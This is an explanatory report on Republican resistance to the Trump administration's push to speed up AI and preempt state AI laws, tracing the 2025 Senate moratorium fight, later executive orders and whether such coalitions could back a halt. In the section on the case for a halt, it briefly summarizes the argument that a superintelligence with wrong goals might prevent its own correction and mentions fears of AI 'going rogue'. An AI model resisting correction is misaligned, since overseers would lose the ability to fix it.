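# Republican opposition to the federal push for faster AI, and whether it could support a halt

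## The federal policy and the Republicans who oppose it

Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has tried to speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by removing federal rules, promoting data center construction, and trying to keep states from regulating AI on their own. This policy can be called federal AI accelerationism. Much of the resistance has come from Trump's own party. Republican governors, state legislators and some senators have fought the attempts to override state law, as has a populist wing of the party that distrusts large technology companies. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. It is unclear whether the Republicans who helped kill that ban would vote for strong limits on AI, let alone a halt to its most advanced forms.

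### The policy of 2025

Three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president. Trump had already revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. Agencies now had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Until the review and changes were finished, they had to grant every available exemption.

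Trump also put three advisers in charge of writing an action plan within 180 days: the national security adviser; Michael Kratsios, the assistant for science and technology; and David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto. The press called Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, the AI czar. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, helped shape the plan, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

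The plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025 and had three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It proposed faster permits for data centers and proposed that agencies consider how heavily a state regulates AI when they award AI-related funding. Even then, the policy included more than deregulation, because the plan also called for the government to evaluate the most capable models for national-security risks.

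The main ally in Congress was Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee. He carried the Senate version of the state-law moratorium, which would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years. Kratsios and Sacks also backed it, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft and Meta among the companies that made it their top priority. After the Senate struck it, Trump targeted state laws in December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summarizes Trump's doctrine as building faster, regulating less and beating China.

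### How the policy changed in 2026

By late 2026 those six words described only part of what the government was doing. In May Trump was about to sign an order on government access to new models before their release. The White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the signing but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Sacks had left the czar's post in March, Reuters reported, to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. Critics complained most loudly that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China. The legal publication Lawfare found another worry more revealing, that a voluntary review might become a licensing system. On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the access window from 90 days to 30.

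As signed, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, may ask whether a model it is still developing counts. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. All of this is voluntary, and Trump added a clause saying that the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing of new models. Still, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a critic's view that the order was a significant loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing".

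Ten days later, on June 12, the government imposed a mandatory restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under the rules that control exports of sensitive technology. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including foreigners on its own staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that the government did not publish its order.

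Later in June the Commerce Department let some trusted American organizations have Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, on terms that *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described as a fragile truce. OpenAI's case was milder. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reported that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the government. OpenAI added that it did not want this to become the long-term default.

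Axios, in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, described the result as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but kept it secret. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only. Some free-market conservatives dislike federal review before release for different reasons. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points out that the Commerce Department already tested models by agreement with the companies, and warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration.

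Still, the June measures dealt with hacking and foreign access, the export controls lasted less than three weeks, and neither limited the training of more capable models. In September 2026 the leaders of several large labs were asking for a slower pace, and Trump called the whole issue a "hoax". He accepted a voluntary accord in which several companies promised internal and external reviews of their work. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October he gave Sacks's old role to Clayton, who opposes a pause. So the government now intervenes in the release of particular models but still rejects general rules and any slowdown in development.

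According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in an order of September 29. The phrase therefore covers AI of every kind in official usage, whereas in the debate over a halt "superintelligence" means only AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Why Republicans split over preemption

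Preemption is when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or bar them from regulating the subject at all, with or without a federal rule to replace theirs. The state-law moratorium of 2025 would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a national standard. Under a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, states would lose some of their power for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

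Republicans who favor preemption argue that because companies usually offer an AI product in every state at once, one large state with strict rules, in practice California, could end up setting them for the country. They also argue that complying with fifty different laws costs money, and that a start-up can afford the lawyers less easily than Google can. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China", and supporters of preemption apply the same reasoning to state laws that slow companies down.

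Their opponents in the party answer that Congress has passed no general AI law, so preemption could remove real protections and put nothing in their place. Many of them defend state authority as a conservative principle in its own right. Many also distrust large technology firms, which conservatives have long accused of censoring them and harming children. These motives often go together, but they can lead to different votes. A legislator who cares about state authority may like AI and want the industry to come to her state. A senator who mainly distrusts the companies might accept preemption if the federal rule were stricter than the state laws it replaced.

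The quarrel is roughly between two factions. The tech right consists of the investors, executives and officials in the Republican coalition who favor fast AI development with few rules. Sacks is its best-known figure. Krishnan, another member, worked in the White House until mid-2026, when he left to start an AI policy institution outside government. Kratsios now co-chairs the science and technology council with Sacks. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, lists Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the council's members.

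The populist right distrusts large technology companies and puts workers, families and local control first. Its leading voices on AI include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, and Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump adviser. Hawley is otherwise a firm ally of the president, so his "populist push" against AI attracted notice in *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), Raw Story's summary of reporting by Politico.

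Trump's accelerationist allies share the populists' suspicion of the leading AI companies. When the labs called for a slower pace, Basu reports, these allies saw it as a ploy to lock in favorable regulations, and Sacks told the companies to slow themselves down. Hawley, by contrast, opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk". Many Republicans belong to neither camp. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina took the danger more seriously than Trump did, but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, with Congress perhaps writing some of them into law later.

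### The case for a halt

A halt is a legally enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, usually imagined as an international agreement. Its advocates include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than design them, and that nobody can yet reliably check what goals the training has produced. Engineers can notice and correct a mistake in a weak system, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be able to prevent the correction, so people might get no second try. Safety research could in principle solve the problem first, but they doubt that it will, because capabilities are improving faster. A company or country that stopped alone would let a rival take the lead, so they want an agreement that binds both the United States and China. Republican votes matter to them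 because the Senate approves a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, and one that the president vetoes needs two-thirds of both chambers.

Clayton objects to a pause because other countries are continuing to develop AI. That is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China. For such an agreement, the main question is whether each side could detect cheating by the other.

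### A scale of limits

Supporting a halt goes much further than opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. To compare the positions in between, this report uses six kinds of demand, ordered roughly by how much they restrict AI development.

| Step | Demand | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State authority | Congress leaves states free to make their own AI laws | The 99 to 1 vote against the state-law moratorium |
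| 2 | Disclosure and child-safety duties | Companies publish how they handle risks, or protect minors who use their products | The public risk frameworks in the Obernolte-Trahan bill |
| 3 | Liability | Companies pay for harm that their systems cause | A law that lets parents sue the maker of a chatbot |
| 4 | Mandatory testing | Developers must have advanced models tested for dangerous abilities | A law that makes a federal safety test a condition of release |
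| 5 | Data-center moratorium | A temporary stop on building or approving data centers | A county that approves no new sites for a year |
| 6 | A ban on superintelligence, or a halt | The law forbids building AI beyond some level | The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |

A person can support one step without supporting the next. A farmer may want a data-center moratorium because of water and electricity prices and have no opinion on superintelligence, and a county moratorium does not stop a company from training a model elsewhere. Some proposals fall between the steps. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns. Their proposal goes beyond testing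 but would still let companies build the models. Trump's June order amounts to a voluntary version of step four. His administration's letter to Anthropic required no vote and had a harsher immediate effect than most of the bills in Congress would.

### Blocking and enacting coalitions

A blocking coalition agrees on what to stop, but not necessarily on what to do instead. The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws formed one. An enacting coalition is large and united enough to pass a particular law. One such coalition passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made fakes, without their consent.

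Blocking a clause is easier than passing a law. Senators can vote down a clause for contradictory reasons, but to pass a law they have to agree on a text, find floor time for it, and get it past the House and the president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September 2026, when public alarm was unusually high, none of several bipartisan safety bills had a critical mass of support. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill for an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was writing another with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and even he could not tell whether it would gain support. The Obernolte-Trahan bill had lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats over preemption. Removing preemption might have brought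 them back, but it was the part that Republicans who wanted a single national market valued most.

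## The Senate vote of July 2025

The moratorium on state AI laws entered Congress in May 2025 as one subsection of a budget bill. Its backers rewrote it several times and finally offered to shorten it from ten years to five, but the Senate removed it seven weeks after it was introduced, by a vote of 99 to 1. Although almost every Republican senator voted to remove it, statements from before the vote suggest that only four to six of the 53 were firm opponents.

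### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its portion of Trump's tax bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A subsection of the section on modernizing federal computer systems barred states and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The Senate's later draft defined the last term broadly enough to include a program that scores loan applicants, if the score materially influences the lender's decision.

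Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period moratorium" a year earlier, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The House text went further than some companies had requested because it offered no national standard in exchange. Google, for example, had asked for preemption together with a national framework for the most capable models.

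Before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the ban to laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. The House then passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists.

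Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd rule bars "extraneous" matter from these bills, such as a provision with no effect on federal spending or revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). If a senator's objection to a passage holds, the Senate strikes only that passage.

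A flat ban on state laws is not a budget measure. Cruz called the House ban "sound policy" in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*, but he expected trouble with the Byrd rule and planned a separate bill in case the ban failed. On June 5 his committee turned the ban into a condition on federal money. It used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which already had $42.45 billion to bring internet service to places that lack it. Cruz added $500 million that states could also spend on AI infrastructure. Only states that stopped enforcing their AI laws for ten years would qualify. Axios (2025) reported that the revised text also replaced "moratorium" with "temporary pause".

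The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, accepted this version on June 21. Many people in Washington, including Vice President JD Vance, had expected a rejection. Jason Van Beek, who spent two decades as a Senate aide and now lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that he had never seen such a ruling.

The House text bound every state, but Cruz's rewrite let a state keep its AI laws if it went without the new money, which averaged only about $10 million per state. California would probably not have given up its laws for that amount. States stood to lose much more if the condition also covered the older $42.45 billion, and the two parties disagreed until the last day about whether it did. Cruz said it covered only the new $500 million, while Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee,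 said it covered all the money. In a memo of June 26, the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) also concluded that the plain text covered the whole program, though they were not certain a court would agree.

That week the parliamentarian reopened her review and asked for a rewrite. She cleared the provision again on the understanding that the conditions would apply only to the new $500 million, according to a release by Senate Democrats quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). States that took none of the new money now faced no penalty. But the amendment that Cruz brought to the floor on the last night, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), still let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that accepted some of the new money and then enforced an AI law. The clause did not explicitly limit the penalty to the new money, so Cantwell's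 complaint still had some basis.

The broadband question was awkward for Republican senators because their states tend to be rural and have small budgets. Obsolete compared Montana with New York, which was due to receive a similar sum from the program. Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3 percent. Conservatives had argued for the ban as a way to restrain California and New York, but Republican states had the strongest reason to accept its terms.

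### The opponents and their reasons

On June 27, seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking them to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the effort. The governors pointed with pride to Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI. They wrote that they "cannot support a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", and objected to Congress "burying" such a change in a large bill without a public debate.

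In the same letter, the governors called the rest of the bill a win and endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance". They wanted to curb the technology's worst excesses and encourage its growth. The letter is good evidence of Republican support for state authority and child-safety duties, but nothing in it favors slower development, so it is not evidence of support for the upper steps of the scale of limits. Neither DeSantis nor Greg Abbott of Texas signed the letter, although DeSantis had criticized the ban separately and Abbott had just approved a broad state AI law.

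On June 3, more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states and both parties had warned Congress that the ban would stop them from protecting residents against deepfake scams, discrimination and job loss, according to MeriTalk. Forty attorneys general, also from both parties, called the proposal "irresponsible" in a letter quoted by StateScoop. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, joined Blackburn and Cantwell at a public event against it on June 18. The ban would have taken power from these officials' own offices. That makes their opposition durable, but it is weak evidence of how strict they want AI rules to be.

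In the House, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause. She called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism", feared for jobs in Georgia, and promised to vote no if the bill came back with the ban still in it. The bill had passed the House by a single vote, so her switch could have defeated it, though Van Beek expected Trump and party leaders to put enormous pressure on her if she were the last holdout. Greene also said that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the machine network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Among the Republican politicians who fought the ban, she referred most plainly to AI escaping human control.

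Steve Bannon's show gave the opponents a way to reach conservative voters. On June 24, Hawley promised on the show to get the ban out of the bill. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, also appeared on it and urged viewers to call their senators and stop what he called "AI amnesty" for big technology firms. The Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025) reports that Davis also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind the Project 2025 plan, opposed the ban too. Thierer, who supported the ban, thought Republican hostility to the large technology companies had been the deciding factor.

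Hawley made a case for individual rights, telling NOTUS that people should be able to protect their personal data, and artists their songs and writing, and that the ban would prevent states from helping them. Blackburn was defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law championed by the Nashville music industry that restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian, saw the ban as federal overreach that would end state experiments with AI rules, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

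Some groups worried about catastrophic risk from superintelligence were part of the coalition against the ban from the start. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, prepared advertisements for conservative audiences on Fox News streaming and Newsmax. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the advertisements would remind viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had warned about AI reaching superhuman ability and "going rogue". But the most influential officials in the coalition argued almost entirely about children, artists, consumers and states' rights.

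Supporters of the ban, such as Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, made the familiar arguments about differing state rules and foreign rivals. Bernie Moreno of Ohio added that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The weakest point in the case for the ban was the claim that state laws contradicted each other. When Obsolete asked for an example of one state requiring what another forbade, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that backed the ban, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions do burden companies, but they don't show that obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because no federal policy would replace the state rules it removed.

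### The last 48 hours

On Sunday evening, June 29, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz. It cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the $500 million condition. States could still enforce "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as child online safety, sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Cruz said on the floor that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

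Critics objected to the wording of the exemption, which protected those laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company could therefore have challenged a state's child-safety law in court by arguing that complying was too burdensome. The words "generally applicable" were also a problem, because they fit a broad consumer law better than one written specifically for AI. The Institute for Law & AI, where Arnold and Bullock work, warned of more litigation and concluded that the text would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Chilson disagreed, telling Reason that the wider exemption made those laws more likely to survive.

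Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Section 230 is the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. On Monday, a coalition of over 130 child safety and consumer protection organizations also wrote to the Senate leaders to object. Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision.

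Blackburn abandoned the deal late on Monday, about a day after announcing it. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* reports that child-safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans had protested. She said the provision could let large technology firms "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell, Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the section.

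She also said that Congress could not block the states until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). So the senator who did most to defeat the ban did not object in principle to federal law overriding state law, but she wanted federal protections first.

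The vote came after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, in a session of amendment votes that had begun the previous morning. Cruz called up the compromise, said it had been "set to pass" a few hours earlier, and withdrew it. He blamed outside interests, including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and left-wing groups. He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had fought him, as Brown and O'Brien pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). He then said that many colleagues would rather not vote and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice, which leaves no record of individual votes, but Blackburn asked for a roll call.

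Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. He opposed the wider tax bill and had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom" to vote as he saw fit. The Senate passed the tax bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4 without the moratorium. The White House said Trump fully supported the Senate's version.

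### What the tally measures

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members on the Democratic side. If all 47 voted to strike the provision, they needed four Republicans to reach 51, because an amendment fails on a tie. The Senate rejected three other amendments in that session by 50 to 50, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

The Republicans who had opposed Cruz most openly were Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, which gave the opponents exactly the four they needed. When Blackburn accepted the compromise, they needed another Republican. When she rejoined them and Collins did too, they had at least five. After that, voting for the ban could not save it and would only put a senator on record against 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups. Dropping the ban also removed a reason for some conservatives to oppose the tax bill,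 which passed without a vote to spare.

Cruz said that his deal would have "passed easily". He had an interest in saying so, and nobody can check the claim because the Senate never voted on the deal. But Jim Steyer, an opponent of Cruz who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that the ban had looked as if it might survive a few hours before the vote. With Blackburn on Cruz's side, the result would probably have depended on two or three senators, such as Collins and Johnson.

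Several Republicans expressed doubts before the vote or put their names to the amendment during the final session.

| Senator | Position | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee) | Asked Thune in a letter to remove the ban; accepted a five-year version, then dropped it | Protection of artists and children |
| Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Promised to do everything he could to kill the ban | Individual rights; favors for large technology firms |
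| Rand Paul (Kentucky) | Said that he would support an amendment to strike it | Federal overreach |
| Ron Johnson (Wisconsin) | Among the most ardent opponents, in the judgment of The Texas Tribune | Ten years "might be a little long" |
| Susan Collins (Maine) | Helped offer the amendment to strike it | Unclear |
| Lisa Murkowski (Alaska) | Cosponsored that amendment, according to the Congressional Record | Unclear |
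| Rick Scott (Florida) | Expressed reservations | Wanted states to be able to "innovate" |
| Kevin Cramer (North Dakota) | Expressed concerns, according to Obsolete | Unclear |
| John Cornyn (Texas) | Expressed concerns and doubted that the ban would pass | Effect on the new Texas AI law |

The first four were on record well before the last night, and Andrews also counts four Republicans who vocally opposed the ban from the beginning. Johnson is the doubtful case, because his remark about the ban's length, reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), suggests he might have accepted five years. Collins and Murkowski bring the number to six. In all, nine Republican senators voiced a doubt, about a sixth of the Republicans in the Senate. When NOTUS asked senators about the ban in late May, as the bill moved from the House to the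 Senate, most Republicans were receptive to its goals even if they had not read it.

This count may be too low. Criticizing the president's main bill was politically risky, so some senators may have kept their objections private. Thirty-two of the 53 Republican senators, including Thune and Rounds, represented states whose governors had signed the letter, and some of those governors presumably phoned their senators to give their views. But senators who objected only in private had not committed themselves to a position, so they could have accepted a better-drafted ban without embarrassment.

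How many of the Republican senators who objected to the ban would have accepted some version of it depends on what they disliked. Cornyn worried about its effect on a particular Texas law, and clearer exemptions might have satisfied him. Blackburn wanted similar protection for Tennessee and briefly thought she had it.

Axios reported that Republicans also disliked the broadband penalty because it put popular internet grants at risk. *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (Axios, 2025) says the link to the grants "backfired" because it gave opponents a warning that every rural state understood. Cruz had attached the money only to get past the Byrd rule, so an ordinary bill would not need it. An ordinary bill could also go through hearings, which would address the governors' complaint about secrecy and Greene's complaint that she had not known what she was voting for.

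The senators who objected to the ban itself wanted different things. Paul disliked federal control over the states, so he would presumably also dislike a federal system for testing AI models. Hawley disliked leaving people without protection from the companies. A strong federal law could provide that protection, and he later wrote several bills with that aim. Cornyn had doubts about the ban but was also reluctant to impose federal regulation, because he did not think Congress could keep up with the technology. All three voted to strike the provision, but they would have had great difficulty writing an AI law together.

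Some commentators took the tally at face value. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, an article for the James Madison Institute, concluded that a similar ban would be "dead on arrival" as a separate bill. The prediction was reasonable, but the 99 votes are a poor reason for it. A separate bill needs 60 votes, so it would have needed seven Democrats even if all 53 Republicans had supported it. After the vote, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee where the ban began, still promised to keep working on it, and Republicans tried again before the end of the year.

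## The defense bill and the executive order of late 2025

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill. They gave up about two weeks later, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. Over the next year the Justice Department backed lawsuits against two states' laws, but no court struck down a state AI law as a result.

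### The attempt through the defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. On November 17, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump endorsed the effort the next day. In a post quoted in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), he demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", either in the defense bill or in a separate one. He warned that China would otherwise catch up and accused some states of trying to produce "Woke AI". That accusation gave conservatives their own reason to dislike state AI laws, and the Justice Department later based its first court case on it.

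Republicans who had fought the July moratorium objected, although House leaders had not published a text showing whether they meant a national standard or another bare ban on enforcing state laws. DeSantis wrote on X that taking AI away from the states would be a "subsidy to Big Tech". He said it would stop states from protecting children, political speech and intellectual property, and from dealing with data centers' demands for power and water. Sanders, who had organized the governors' letter in June, told her party to drop the plan. Greene again defended states' right to make their own laws. More than 200 state legislators and 36 attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress to oppose the plan.

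These were mostly the same arguments as in the summer, with data centers now more prominent. Nobody in this group asked for AI research to slow down. The plan also had few visible supporters. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that neither Thune nor Johnson had done much to promote it.

On December 2 Scalise said that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that leaders would look for another. He did not say whose votes were missing. Unlike the July budget bill, a defense bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it alone. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had already called the language a "poison pill", and Democratic opposition alone could have blocked it. The Republican objections made it harder for Scalise to keep his party united, but it is hard to say how much they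 mattered because Congress never voted on the language. The episode is weaker evidence of Republican resistance than the July fight, in which a handful of Republican senators made the difference.

### What Trump ordered

White House staff were drafting an executive order while Scalise was negotiating. Trump signed it with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks at his side. In the Federal Register text, Trump calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and says that until Congress writes one, his administration must "check the most onerous and excessive laws". He gave instructions to five parts of the government.

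The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The order does not define "onerous", but the list had to include any law that requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The only law Trump named was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

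As written, these criteria could also cover laws in Republican states. If the commerce secretary considered Utah's AI disclosure rule too burdensome, nothing in the order would keep Utah off the list.

The funding threat used the same broadband program that Cruz had used in the summer. The administration had rewritten the program's rules to make states choose cheaper ways of connecting homes, and about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion was left over. States hoped to spend this money, known as non-deployment funds, on things other than building networks. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states on the list ineligible for it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The sum was about forty times the $500 million of new money in Cruz's last version. The parliamentarian had cleared Cruz's condition on the understanding that it didn't affect this older money, but Trump threatened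 to withhold it without a vote in Congress.

He also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, meaning those whose recipients the agency chooses. Agencies were to decide whether they could require states receiving these grants either to have no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while the grant lasted.

The executive order also gave assignments to two independent commissions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that change a model's output.

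Finally, the AI czar and the science adviser were to draft a proposal for Congress. The order's exemptions appear only in the instructions for this proposal, which was not to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on the state's own purchase and use of AI. Other exemptions could follow.

Those exemptions do not bind the Justice Department or the agencies that award grants. Under the text, the task force could sue over a state child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could list such a law as onerous. The White House said separately that it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. But a governor could not enforce that assurance in court.

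Sacks's office had a role in almost every part of the plan, including advising on which laws to challenge and helping write the proposal for Congress. This added to the populists' suspicion that technology investors were making the policy. Bannon mocked the order as unenforceable and accused the "tech bros" of driving Trump's voters away from him.

Other Republicans wanted the administration to use the order quickly. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Gabe Evans and another House Republican told the Commerce Department that a patchwork of state rules threatened American leadership, and that general consumer laws already covered many AI risks. Evans represents a district in Colorado, the state Trump had singled out.

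### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and regulations that agencies make under powers Congress has given them can override state law. An executive order is a president's instruction to his own officials, so Trump's order "does not itself preempt state laws", as the law firm Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* puts it. DeSantis made the same point a few days before the signing, adding that Congress could in theory override the states but probably lacked the votes.

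JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the order with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act. Congress used those laws to limit what states could do, whereas the task force has to defeat state laws in court one at a time. Companies have to obey a state law until a judge blocks it. Trump's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic took effect at once because Congress had long ago given the Commerce Department power over exports. No statute gives the Justice Department similar power over state AI laws.

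The administration therefore had to rely on other legal routes, and each has a weakness.

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law. Trump complained that some state AI laws regulate beyond the state's borders. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all the farms affected were elsewhere. A state law is therefore not invalid merely because it affects companies in other states.

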